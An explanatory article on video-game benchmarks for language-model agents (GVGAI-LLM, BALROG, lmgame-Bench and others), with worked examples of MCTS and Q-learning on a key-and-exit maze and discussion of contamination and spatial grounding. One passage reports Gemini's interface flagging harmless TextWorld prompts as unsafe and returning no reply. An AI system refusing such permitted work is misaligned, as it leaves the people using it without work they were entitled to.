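# Video-game benchmarks for language-model agents, and how to compare them fairly with tree-search and reinforcement-learning agents

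## Game environments and the three kinds of agent

A video-game benchmark is a set of games, with a scoring method, that researchers use to measure how well a computer program makes decisions. The program receives a description of the scene, responds with an action such as "left" or "shoot", receives the resulting scene, and repeats this until the game ends. Researchers use games because they are inexpensive to run and can be scored automatically. In recent years they have begun testing large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots, in this way. An LLM can explain how to get out of a maze, but these benchmarks measure whether it can actually get out, rereading the map at every turn and dealing with the consequences of its mistakes.

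Two older kinds of program play the same games. A tree-search agent tries out possible futures in a simulator before choosing a move. A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent plays a game many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Comparing an LLM agent with both is tricky because the three have very different resources available when they choose a move.

### A game as a sequence of decisions

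*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal description of a single-player game. The environment is the program that runs the game. It starts in a state s₀, which comes from one of the game's level layouts. At each step i, the player receives an observation oᵢ of the current state sᵢ and picks a legal action aᵢ. The environment then moves to a new state sᵢ₊₁ and returns a reward rᵢ, which may be zero. An episode is one full run of the game, from the starting state until some ending condition holds at step N. The player aims to maximize the total reward and, where the game has a win condition, to meet it. These are separate aims, since a player may collect many points without winning.

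The state is everything that determines what can happen next, and the observation is the part of it that the player sees. Some games show the player nearly the whole state, while others hide objects and leave the player to guess.

Textbooks call this structure a Markov decision process. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, defines it by five parts: the set of states S; the set of actions A; the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′; the reward R for that transition; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the game got there. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. All three kinds of agent are ways of arriving at a policy.

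### VGDL and a small maze with a key

Writing a new video game usually takes a lot of work, which makes it hard to test programs on unfamiliar games. Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a compact text format for simple two-dimensional games, removes most of that work. The idea came out of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and Schaul turned it into a working language in the 2013 paper *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*. A VGDL game consists of two text files. The level file is a grid of characters that sets where everything starts. The game file has four blocks, which define the objects, or "sprites", that can exist, what happens when two of them touch, how the game ends, and which character in the level file stands for which sprite.

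The example from here on is SpatialGame2, a maze game that Jiwatode and colleagues built in 2026. The avatar, the figure that the player controls, must fetch a key and carry it to a locked exit. This is the largest of the game's five levels, with the avatar (`A`) two cells below its starting point. A `w` is a wall, `k` the key, `e` the exit and a dot open floor.

```
     0123456789
  0  wwwwwwwwww
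  1  w...w....w
  2  w.w.w.ww.w
  3  wAw.k.w..w
  4  w.www.w..w
  5  w...w.w..w
  6  www.w.w..w
  7  w...w....w
  8  w.wwwwwe.w
  9  wwwwwwwwww
```

The avatar starts at row 3, column 1. A wall divides the maze from top to bottom, and the key sits in its only gap. The shortest solution takes fifteen moves: two up, two right, two down and one right to the key, then one right, four down, two right and one down to the exit. Moving down from the start leads into a corridor that winds through nine cells to a dead end in the lower left corner.

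Seven lines of the game file carry nearly all the rules.

| Line in the game file | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `avatar wall > stepBack` | An avatar that walks into a wall goes back to the cell it came from, so the move is wasted. |
| `nokey key > transformTo stype=withkey scoreChange=1 killSecond=True` | When an avatar without the key touches the key, it becomes an avatar with the key. The key disappears and the score rises by 1. |
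| `exit nokey > stepBack` | The exit does not open to an avatar without the key. |
| `exit withkey > killSprite scoreChange=2` | When an avatar with the key touches the exit, the exit disappears and the score rises by 2. |
| `SpriteCounter stype=exit limit=0 win=True` | Once no exit is left, the player has won. |
| `SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False` | Once no avatar is left, the player has lost. |
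| `Timeout limit=6000 win=False` | After 6,000 steps the player has lost. |

The game has no inventory, so the second line uses a change of sprite to show that the avatar has the key. "Nokey" and "withkey" are both avatar sprites, and picking up the key replaces the first with the second. A player can therefore tell from the map whether the avatar has the key. Apart from the step count, the map contains everything needed to make a good decision.

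In VGDL, an effect such as `stepBack` or `killSprite` applies to the sprite named first in the line, so the third line applies `stepBack` to the exit, which never moves. Schaul's Zelda-like game has the same nokey and withkey pair but names the two sprites in the opposite order, so the avatar steps back instead. In SpatialGame2, an avatar without the key could perhaps stand on the exit, but the exit would stay where it is and the game would go on. This never happens in this level because the avatar can't reach the exit without passing over the key.

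A VGDL file needs a program to run it, usually General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a Java engine and competition that began in 2014. Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* reports that the collection held 140 single-player and 60 two-player games by July 2019, with five levels each. The organisers test competitors on unseen games so that nobody can win by hand-tailoring a program to one game.

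The agent chooses an action at every frame. Each game allows some subset of six actions: left, right, up, down, "use" (shooting, for example) and "nil", which does nothing. SpatialGame2 allows the four directions and nil. The agent receives a structured report with the score, the time step, the position of every visible sprite, and a history of what the avatar has touched. It then has 40 milliseconds to respond. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the engine plays nil instead, and if it takes longer than 50, it is disqualified from the competition.

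*General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes two main settings for game-playing agents. In the planning setting, the agent gets a forward model, which is a simulator of the game it is playing. The agent can use `copy` to duplicate the current state and `advance` to apply an action to the duplicate and see the result, without advancing the real game. The learning setting has no forward model. The agent can't read the VGDL file in either setting, so it has to work out the rules from what happens.

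### The language-model agent

The LLM agent, by contrast, receives the rules. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) adapts the engine so that a language model can play through text alone, and its loop is a good standard example.

A module called the translator reads the game file and turns its rules into English. For SpatialGame2, the output would include a sentence such as "If the avatar touches the key, it becomes an avatar with the key." That text is the model's only source for this particular game's rules, so the translation has to be correct. In one example, Li and colleagues translate the line `avatar key > killSprite` as the key disappearing and the avatar obtaining it, but under the engine's convention that line would destroy the avatar.

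At each step the software then builds a prompt from five parts: the rules in prose, with some strategy suggestions; a numbered list of actions, in which 4 means up; a sprite mapping, which gives the character for each kind of object; the current map in ASCII characters; and the avatar's position. The sample prompt also lists objects by coordinates. For the maze above, the list would include entries equivalent to "row 3, column 1: avatar without key" and "row 3, column 4: key". The model replies with the number of one action and a one-line reason. The engine carries out the action and updates the map, and the loop repeats.

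The prompt at each step does not include past states or the model's past actions. If the avatar has just walked down the dead-end corridor and come back, the next prompt does not show this. In a game like this one, memory is in principle unnecessary, since the best move depends only on the present map. In practice, the agent must solve the maze again at each step, and if it misreads the map at row 3, it cannot notice that it made the same mistake ten steps earlier. Li and colleagues also tried a version with a short history of up to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but their standard setting has no memory.

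Each step of the procedure takes about 5,000 tokens for an ordinary model and about 8,000 for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At those rates, a perfect fifteen-move run through the maze would use between 75,000 and 120,000 tokens.

Nearly every step of the loop can be designed differently. Jiwatode and colleagues, for instance, replace the characters on the map with words ("wall", "floor", "nokey"), have an LLM write the description of the rules from the game file, and in some runs ask for five or ten moves at a time. The software around the model is called the harness, and it can affect the outcome considerably.

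### The tree-search agent

A tree-search agent has no description of the game at all. It has the forward model, and it experiments.

The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The agent builds a tree whose root is the current state s and whose branches are actions. For each action a, it records N(s,a), the number of times it has tried a from state s, and Q(s,a), the average result. It then repeats four operations until time runs out.

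1. Selection. Starting at the root, the agent follows the most promising branch, and then the most promising branch below that, until it comes to a point where some action is still untried.
2. Expansion. It adds that action to the tree as a new node.
3. Rollout. From the new node it plays random moves in the simulator, either to the end of the game or up to some fixed length, and evaluates the state it ends in.
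4. Backup. It adds the result to the averages of all the nodes it passed through on the way down, and raises their visit counts by one.

When time is up, the agent plays the action that it has tried most often from the root.

"Most promising" needs a definition, because the agent has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves about which it knows little. The usual rule, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), selects the action with the highest value of

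Q(s,a) + C × √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state itself. The first term favours actions with good results so far. The second is a bonus for neglected actions, which shrinks as an action collects visits and grows slowly while the agent spends its time elsewhere. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Suppose the avatar has reached row 2, column 3. The key is two moves away, down and then right. A simulation scores 1 if it picks up the key and 0 otherwise, and C is 1. The tallies after 20 simulations, invented for this example, are as follows.

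| Action | Visits | Successes | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| left (into a wall) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| up | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| right (into a wall) | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| nil | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Down has by far the best record, but the rule selects left because left has been tried only three times, with one lucky success, and is worth trying again. In the simulator, the avatar bumps into the wall and stays put. The agent adds a node below "left", plays random moves from there, and fails to find the key. Backup raises the visits to "left" from 3 to 4 and lowers its average from 0.33 to 0.25, which reduces its total to 1.12. Down now has the highest total, 1.25, so the next simulation goes there. With C at 0.5, the agent would have selected down from the start, because down's total would have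 been 0.97 and left's 0.83.

A position so near the key makes the method look better than it is. *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that GVGAI's sample MCTS agent averages about 480 calls to `advance` in its 40 milliseconds, enough for 48 sequences of ten moves. From the avatar's position on the map above, the key is seven exact moves away, and only about one in 2,200 random ten-move sequences reaches it. The chance that any of the 48 sequences does so is roughly 2 per cent. Until one does, every action has an average of zero, so UCT spreads its visits evenly.

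Rolling-horizon evolution (RHEA) and Open Loop Expectimax Tree Search (OLETS) are related to MCTS. RHEA generates whole sequences of moves instead of keeping a tree. It scores each sequence by the state in which it ends, mixes and mutates the better ones, and plays the first move of the best. GVGAI's sample version uses ten sequences of ten moves each. OLETS, which Adrien Couëtoux wrote for the 2014 competition, keeps the tree but drops the random rollouts. It values a move by combining the average reward seen at its node with the best value among the moves that follow.

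*Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (2016) explains that an "open-loop" agent fixes a sequence of actions without regard to the states it passes through. A node in an open-loop tree represents a sequence of moves, such as "up, up, right", and stores no particular position, so the agent simulates the sequence again each time it passes through the node. In a game with randomness, the same moves may end in a different position each time. SpatialGame2 has no randomness, so repeating the simulation doesn't change where a sequence ends.

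### The reinforcement-learning agent

A search agent can start playing a game it has never seen without any training. A reinforcement-learning agent needs a great deal of training before it plays well, as *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* points out about one well-known RL method. Once trained, however, it can play without a simulator.

The central quantity is again called Q(s,a), but it has a slightly different meaning here. It is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A perfect player's values for the maze can be calculated by hand. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving up from the avatar's position on the map is worth 2.68, since the key's 1 point and the exit's 2 points are seven and fifteen moves away. Moving down is worth 2.63, because going down and coming back takes two extra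 moves. An agent with these values would only need to choose the action with the higher one.

An agent that does not know them can learn them by a method called Q-learning. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, it corrects its old estimate a little:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that all estimates begin at zero and α is 0.1. The first time the avatar happens to move onto the key from the cell beside it, the estimate for that move rises to 0.1. Some episodes later, the avatar steps into that same neighbouring cell from above. This step earns no reward, but the cell now has a move with an estimate of 0.1, so the estimate for the step rises to 0.0099. Over many episodes, nonzero estimates spread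 backwards from the key, one cell at a time.

A table with one entry per state and action is enough for this maze, but a game with dozens of moving objects has far too many states for that. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the game state as input and outputs one estimate per action, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. To keep training stable, the agent stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them, and it computes its targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. It also sometimes acts at random to discover rewards. Li and colleagues' DQN agent chooses every action at random at first, and the share of random actions falls to 2 per cent over the first tenth of training.

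Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the policy directly and belongs to the family of methods Plaat calls actor-critic. One network, the actor, gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from a state. The agent plays for a number of steps at a time (2,048 in Li and colleagues' set-up), then compares the reward it received with the critic's prediction. Training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. "Proximal" means that PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, because a large update based on one lucky batch can ruin a working policy.

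Neither agent reads text. In Li and colleagues' version, the network receives the grid as whole numbers, one for each kind of object. The number for the key has no connection with the word "key" or with doors, so the network learns what it means only from what happens in training when the avatar reaches the key.

### What each agent has in hand

Put all three agents at row 2, column 3, with the key two moves away, and ask for the next action.

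| | LLM agent | Tree-search agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | A text map, a sprite mapping and coordinates | A state object that it can copy | A grid of number codes |
| The rules | A prose translation of the game file | No statement of them, but a simulator that obeys them | No statement of them |
| Possible futures | Only those that it works out in its own reasoning | Hundreds of simulated steps before each move | None |
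| Earlier plays of this game | None | None | Many, condensed into the weights of a network |
| Knowledge from elsewhere | Whatever its training text contained about keys, doors and mazes | A hand-written evaluation, such as score plus a large bonus for winning | None |

The three agents would respond differently if the designer changed one line of the game so that touching the key destroyed the avatar. The LLM agent would read the new rule in its next prompt, provided that the translator rendered it correctly, but would then have to give that rule more weight than everything it had learned about keys being useful. The search agent would find that simulations in which it touched the key ended in a loss, and would avoid the key without any notion of what a key is. The RL agent would still go down, then right, and would lose every episode until someone retrained it.

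## How playing a game differs from following instructions

An instruction-following test gives a language model a request and checks whether the reply complies. The best-known early example is IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023. Its roughly 500 prompts contain requirements such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. A short program checks these using only the request and the reply, by counting the words or looking for commas.

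In goal-directed play, the model receives a goal and has to find the actions that achieve it. In the maze from the previous section, the avatar is at row 2, column 3, and the key is two moves away, down and then right. If the prompt says "move down", a checker can confirm that the reply gives the number for "down" without looking at the map. If the prompt says only that the avatar must carry the key to the exit, "down" and "right" are both well-formed, legal replies, but "down" leads towards the key and "right" leads into a wall. A checker needs the map and the rules to tell which reply is better, and in longer games it often also needs to see how the game turns out.

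Playing a game and following instructions overlap, because an LLM agent has to follow instructions to play at all. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) count this among the requirements of *BALROG*, their six-game benchmark, where a model has to read the rules, understand the available actions and produce valid ones.

### Commands inside a game world

Two older environments, ALFWorld and BabyAI, are hard to classify. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as cleaning an object and putting it on a table. BabyAI is a small grid world with commands such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key". Li and colleagues class both as instruction-following frameworks because the tasks focus on carrying out text commands. But Paglieri and colleagues include BabyAI among the six games in BALROG, along with NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master.

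A command in BabyAI states the goal, but the agent has to choose the moves. An agent that reads that a key is one step to the right and two steps forward still has to work out when to turn and when to walk, and nobody can tell from the reply "turn left" alone whether it is carrying out the command. The same is true of ALFWorld. A task is a game if the request specifies only the outcome and not the agent's output, so both environments are games even though their goals are given as commands.

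BabyAI is a very easy game. Paglieri and colleagues classify it as requiring navigation and exploration, but not managing resources, working out how the world behaves or planning far ahead, and a task takes about ten turns. The main difficulty left is spatial grounding, which means connecting words or symbols to positions. Even so, the models of 2024 had marked trouble with tasks that required putting one object next to another.

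### The case for game benchmarks

The argument for testing language models on games has three premises:

- Winning takes spatial grounding, a grasp of symbolic dynamics (the rules by which things in the game change) and reactive choice (acting in a world that changes by itself).
- Instruction-following tests do not exercise these abilities.
- A game score reflects these abilities and not something else.

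If all three hold, game scores have what psychologists call construct validity, meaning they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Each of the three is true only with qualifications.

Whether winning takes spatial skill depends on the interface as much as on the game. *ORAK* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of 12 commercial games, from *Street Fighter III* to *StarCraft II*. In its version of *Super Mario*, Mario keeps running to the right and the model chooses only how high he jumps. The actions in *Street Fighter III* include "move closer", so the model does not need to know which side its opponent is on. Eight people rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities, including rule following, on a scale from 1 to 3. By their ratings, action games rely heavily on spatial reasoning, while *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama, and *Her Story*, in which the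 player searches police interviews, depend more on logic and long texts.

A player may also get a respectable score without skill. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games. In the sliding-tile game *2048*, random moves scored 100.4 on the benchmark's scale, and GPT-4o scored 106.7 with the benchmark's aids switched on. The first premise therefore has to be argued for each game and interface, at minimum by comparing scores with a random player's.

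IFEval leaves these abilities out, since none of its prompts requires a map, but BabyAI tests them, if it counts as an instruction test. Even when a test leaves out an ability, its scores can still predict that ability, because models that are stronger in general tend to be stronger at everything. To show that game scores add information, researchers would have to give the same models both games and instruction tests and find that the rankings differ.

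The weakest of the three premises is that a game score reflects only these abilities. A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to play, or rise because the model has memorized the game.

### Losing on format

*LLM CHESS* (2025) illustrates how large the formatting problem can be. Models play chess by issuing commands, such as requesting the legal moves or making a move, and the software stops a game after too many unusable replies. In a subset of 76 models, 54 had games that ended abnormally. Too many unusable replies caused about 65 per cent of these abnormal endings. Of the individual mistakes, 62 per cent were replies from which the software could not extract an action, and 38 per cent were illegal moves. Recording these games simply as losses would make some models look worse at chess than they are.

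If a model's reply contains no valid action, BALROG's software sends the model an error message, plays a default move such as "do nothing" or "north", and logs the event so that researchers can count such errors later. A formatting error then wastes a turn instead of ending the game, although a wasted turn next to a monster may still be fatal.

In TextWorld, another game in BALROG, the player explores rooms and cooks meals by typing commands. Google's interface often flagged these harmless prompts as unsafe and returned no reply, so Paglieri and colleagues could not finish the evaluation and recorded 0 per cent for both Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21 per cent overall with that zero included, and about 25 per cent over the other five games.

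### Winning from memory

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material. Popular games are especially prone to it because fans publish transcripts, maps and walkthroughs.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the script of *Ace Attorney*. They prompted 11 models to write out the evidence list and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how close each text came to the real script. Models that reproduced the script more closely also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. The team then replaced the names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the background and key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required them to give causes and evidence for each action. Among six models, the correlation between script similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant.

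Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the correlation disappears is too strong. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation of 0.62 is therefore not significant, but the models may still have relied heavily on remembering the script. They may also not have relied on it at all, because a stronger model may both recall more text and argue better. The rewritten game is clearly the better test, but these results don't establish that remembering the script has no effect on its scores.

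The models showed much weaker signs of having memorized *Super Mario Bros.* They were poor at putting ten shuffled frames from the opening level in order, and their accuracy did not correlate significantly with their game scores. OpenAI's o3 also wrote a description of the opening level, which had a similarity of 0.75 to the real description. That is lower than the 0.84 similarity between the real descriptions of the first two levels, so o3 described something like a generic Mario level, with pipes and question blocks in plausible places, rather than the opening level specifically.

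Knowing general strategy differs from memorising a walkthrough, because a model still has to apply the strategy to the current state of the game. For example, good players of *2048* keep their largest tile in a corner. The benchmark's own prompts include this tip, but the model still has to apply it to the current board.

### What lmgame-Bench scores go together with

Comparing how different tests rank the same models can help show what each test measures. Hu and colleagues compared eight models' ranks on the games with their ranks on 20 existing benchmarks, leaving out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores varied too much between runs. Ranks in *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated with ranks in mathematics and coding. *Tetris* and *2048* correlated with puzzle benchmarks, *Candy Crush* with coding, and *Ace Attorney* with a language test.

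The team also tried to predict each game's ranking as a weighted sum of rankings in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. For Sokoban, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking, and mathematics and coding had the largest weights.

This evidence is thin because the model for each game fits six numbers (five weights and a constant) to only eight data points, which makes a close fit easy to get. The weights also depend heavily on which areas are included. In the main analysis, the *Tetris* model gives similar weights to mathematics (1.98) and coding (2.22). When the team replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, the puzzle weight was 6.56, while coding fell to 0.46 and mathematics to almost zero. The main model barely fits the *2048* results, with a correlation of 0.25.

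IFEval is not among the 20 benchmarks either. The closest is MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations and which the study classifies as a language benchmark. The correlations therefore do not show whether models that score well on games also score well on instruction following.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a more informative design for another game, *Earthborne Rangers*. It plots each model's score against an index of general capability, with a line showing the score the index predicts. A model above the line plays better than its general capability suggests. Only departures from the line are evidence of an ability specific to the game. Replacing the index with an instruction-following score would directly test whether games measure anything beyond instruction following.

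### What training on one game did for other tasks

An experiment can test for a shared skill more directly than a correlation can. If two tasks draw on the same skill, practice at one should help with the other. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section. They trained one copy on a simplified *Sokoban* with one box on a 6×6 board, and another on a *Tetris* with a 4×4 board and two kinds of block. The table gives success rates in per cent.

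| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Tetris*, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, state drawn as a 2D table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Stacking blocks, state described in prose | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
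| Simulated online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on Sokoban mostly improved scores on tasks with a grid. The clearest case is block stacking, where the score tripled when the blocks were presented as a table but did not improve when they were described in prose. Mathematics scores did not change, although at 89.5 per cent they had little room to rise, and database query scores fell. Training on school mathematics alone did little or nothing to improve scores on the games. This counts against the idea that the correlation between Sokoban and mathematics scores reflects a shared skill, and models that are strong overall would produce the same correlation.

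Much of the gain on the shopping task after Sokoban training may come from the answer format rather than from transfer to practical work. Training added 12 points when the model had to write out its thoughts before acting, but dropping that requirement raised the untrained model's score by 31 points, from 7.0 to 37.9. Without written thoughts, the better of two Sokoban-trained models scored 43.8, 6 points above the untrained model.

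In their conference slides for *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues ask whether the model had learned only the format. As evidence that it had not, they cite the 2D block-stacking task, where a trained model scored 29.5 and the untrained model scored 9.0 and 12.8 under the two formats. This is a good answer for block stacking, but the same doubt remains about the shopping result. The abstract of the conference paper, *lmgame-Bench* (2026), no longer mentions the training experiments.

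In the Orak paper, Park and colleagues make the broader claim that fine-tuning a smaller model on recorded games improves its performance on unseen games, mathematics and web tasks. The smaller model learns by imitating games played by larger models such as GPT-4o, including their written reflections and plans. Any improvement in mathematics could therefore come from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and might have occurred even if the text had not been about games.

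### Knowing and doing in NetHack

BALROG provides the best evidence that playing a game takes more than knowledge a model can state. Its 2024 results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with an average of 32.6 per cent across the six games, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.3. In NetHack, the best model, o1-preview, scored 1.6 per cent. A NetHack score corresponds to the chance, based on records of human games, that a person who got that far went on to win.

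Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about NetHack outside the game, then checked how they played. One question was whether eating rotten food has consequences. All seven models said a player should avoid it, but five ate it while playing. Another question was about climbing the stairs on the first level, which ends the game at once. Only three models gave the right advice, and two of them climbed the stairs anyway. The other four also left the dungeon, but their mistake was not knowing the rule, rather than failing to act on it.

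Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The question about rotten food mentions the danger, while in the game the player has to notice that a particular piece of food is rotten. Monster corpses in NetHack rot over time, and the models saw only their last 16 observations, so they could lose track of how old a corpse was. They also had to output an action directly, without being prompted to reason first. Part of the gap also looks like a failure to follow instructions, because models died from overeating after the prompt had advised against it.

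Hu and colleagues' slides describe a similar case in *Super Mario Bros.* A model correctly wrote that Mario needed momentum and height to clear a pipe, but then chose the wrong length of jump. It received one image after each action, so it could not see how high the last jump had gone, which it needed to know to choose the right length.

Researchers still use BALROG. Its creators maintain the official leaderboard, and Epoch AI's *BALROG* page takes its results from there. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests agents that keep a searchable log of their play. It uses the leaderboard's standard NetHack agent as a reference and runs it with newer models. That agent still sees only 16 observations and has no tools, so the standard test still includes the restriction that may have widened the gap in 2024.

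### One hundred games instead of six

In a benchmark of six games, the quirks of one game can change a model's average score a lot. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* for sampling from all the games that people make for one another. They reason that people design games around skills that matter to them, so a system that could learn any such game as quickly as a person would have much of what we call general intelligence.

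As a first step, the researchers built 100 games. They began with about 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store, plus popular independent games from Steam, kept those with many reviews and high ratings, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which were suitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each game in JavaScript, and a person played it and requested corrections until it worked. Each game took about half an hour to make. In the study, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models played the same games, which paused after every second of play so that the models could reply.

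The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score. This is a geometric mean across games, with the human median set to 100 and any score below 1 raised to 1, and it doesn't show how much results varied between games. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games and reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human level on most of the others. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65 would also have a geometric mean of 8.5, although its arithmetic mean would be 18.

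The models did about as badly on games that require little timing or coordination, so slow reactions do not explain the result. They did worst on games that three annotators had rated as placing high demands on memory, planning and learning how the world works.

Using many games averages out the oddities of each one, but not the features they all share. All 100 games run in the same software, with the same reply format and one-second pauses. All can be played on a keyboard within a few minutes, and none needs much specialist knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the seven models tested, also screened the games, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, is a close relative of the model that wrote them. Whether this helped either model is unknown.

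### The main suites

Six suites come up repeatedly in this field. Li and colleagues class two of them, VideoGameBench and ARC-AGI-3, as purely visual.

| Suite | What the model observes | Pace | Whether the rules are told | Baselines other than LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI-LLM | ASCII map, sprite mapping, coordinates | The game waits for each reply | Yes, translated into prose | Three search agents, two RL agents |
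| BALROG | Text, plus an ASCII map in the NetHack games; image optional | The game waits | Basic rules, actions and tips; players must discover much of NetHack | None |
| lmgame-Bench | Screenshots, or text tables and object lists | The game waits, even in *Super Mario Bros.* | Yes, with strategy tips in *2048* | Random play |
| Orak | Text taken from the game's internal state; image optional | One decision per step | The task and the available actions | Built-in opponents in two games |
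| VideoGameBench | Screen images | Real time, with a separate version that pauses | Goals and controls only | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A grid of coloured cells | Turn by turn | No | Human action counts |

Only GVGAI-LLM includes language-model, tree-search and reinforcement-learning agents. Without all three, it is harder to tell whether a low score reflects a hard game or a weak player. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm could easily solve BabyAI. An LLM agent that fails at BabyAI has therefore failed at an easy task, but readers can't learn this from BALROG's own tables.

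### New games and new levels

Benchmark designers usually guard against memorisation by generating levels that did not exist when the model was trained, because a memorised sequence of moves does not help an agent on a new map. In GVGAI, adding a level to a game takes only a new text file. NetHack builds a new dungeon from each random seed, the number that starts its random number generator.

A high score on newly generated levels, however, may simply mean that the generator makes easy ones. Li and colleagues tested models on two sets of Sokoban levels with the same rules and similar grid sizes, one made by a generator and the other taken from XSokoban, a public collection by human designers. Gemini 3 Flash won 68 per cent of its runs on the generated levels and 4 per cent on the human-made ones, while o3-mini won 52 per cent and 0 per cent. The models did far worse on the human-made levels,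 even though public levels are more likely to appear in training data, because human designers make puzzles that require longer plans and in which early mistakes do more harm.

Levels also stop being new once people reuse them. *AutoMem* (2026), which trains agents to manage their own memory in BALROG games, reports results on ten fixed seeds, 42 to 51. Fixed seeds make results comparable, but they also limit an otherwise endless supply of dungeons to a few, and developers could unintentionally tune an agent to those few.

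Hidden games are a stronger safeguard. Ying and colleagues published 10 per cent of their games and kept the rest private. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho at 100 per cent on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, at a cost of $2,986. Anyone can study those games while building an agent, so the result does not show how Tycho would do on games its developers have never seen.

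A hidden game can still be familiar to a model. Participants in Ying and colleagues' study rated how closely the rebuilt games matched the mechanics of their originals, and the average was 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games. The team wanted that fidelity, but it means that a model can use whatever it has read about the original. A new maze with a key and a locked exit has the same weakness, because an agent can do well by assuming that keys are useful. The altered game at the end of the previous section, in which the key destroys the avatar, would expose that assumption even though the map is the same.

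## Spatial grounding: knowing where things are

Spatial grounding is the ability to connect symbols or pixels to positions. The term often covers three skills worth distinguishing: locating objects, judging which objects are next to each other, and planning a path.

In the maze from the first section, a model locates the objects correctly if it reports the avatar at row 3, column 1 and the key at row 3, column 4. Moving right then looks sensible, because the key is three cells away on the same row. A model that also judges adjacency correctly will detect the wall at column 2 and identify the cells above and below as the only open neighbours. It may still choose the wrong one, because it has to follow both paths around their corners to find that up leads to the key in seven moves and down leads into the dead-end corridor.

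If a benchmark records only the move "right", researchers can't tell whether the model got the key's position wrong or overlooked the wall. The move "down" is more likely to be a planning error, but the model may also have misread a cell further along the route.

### Why "above" is harder than "beside"

A language model receives a text map as one long string, row by row, with a line break after each row. Each row of the maze has ten characters and a line break, so the cell at row r and column c is character 11r + c, counting rows, columns and characters from 0. The avatar is character 34. Its left and right neighbours are characters 33 and 35, but the cells above and below it are characters 23 and 45. To find what is above the avatar, the model has to look back eleven characters, and further on a wider map.

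Models also read text in chunks called tokens. A run of walls such as `wwwwwwwwww` may become one or two tokens, so counting tokens along a row does not give the column. Writing each cell as a separate word, as Jiwatode and colleagues do, should reduce this problem but makes the map longer.

### Spatial errors in GVGAI-LLM

Li and colleagues saw spatial errors when models played GVGAI games. Some models reversed up and down or mixed up rows and columns. On sparse maps, some treated distant objects as adjacent because the objects were on the same line of text. Others kept moving the avatar into a wall between it and a key, so they could apparently identify the goal but not find a way around the wall.

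To measure how often agents got stuck, the team counted "bumps", steps on which the avatar's position did not change, and found the longest run of them in each episode. This longest run averaged 137 steps in the 1,899 episodes that agents lost and 14 steps in the 347 they won.

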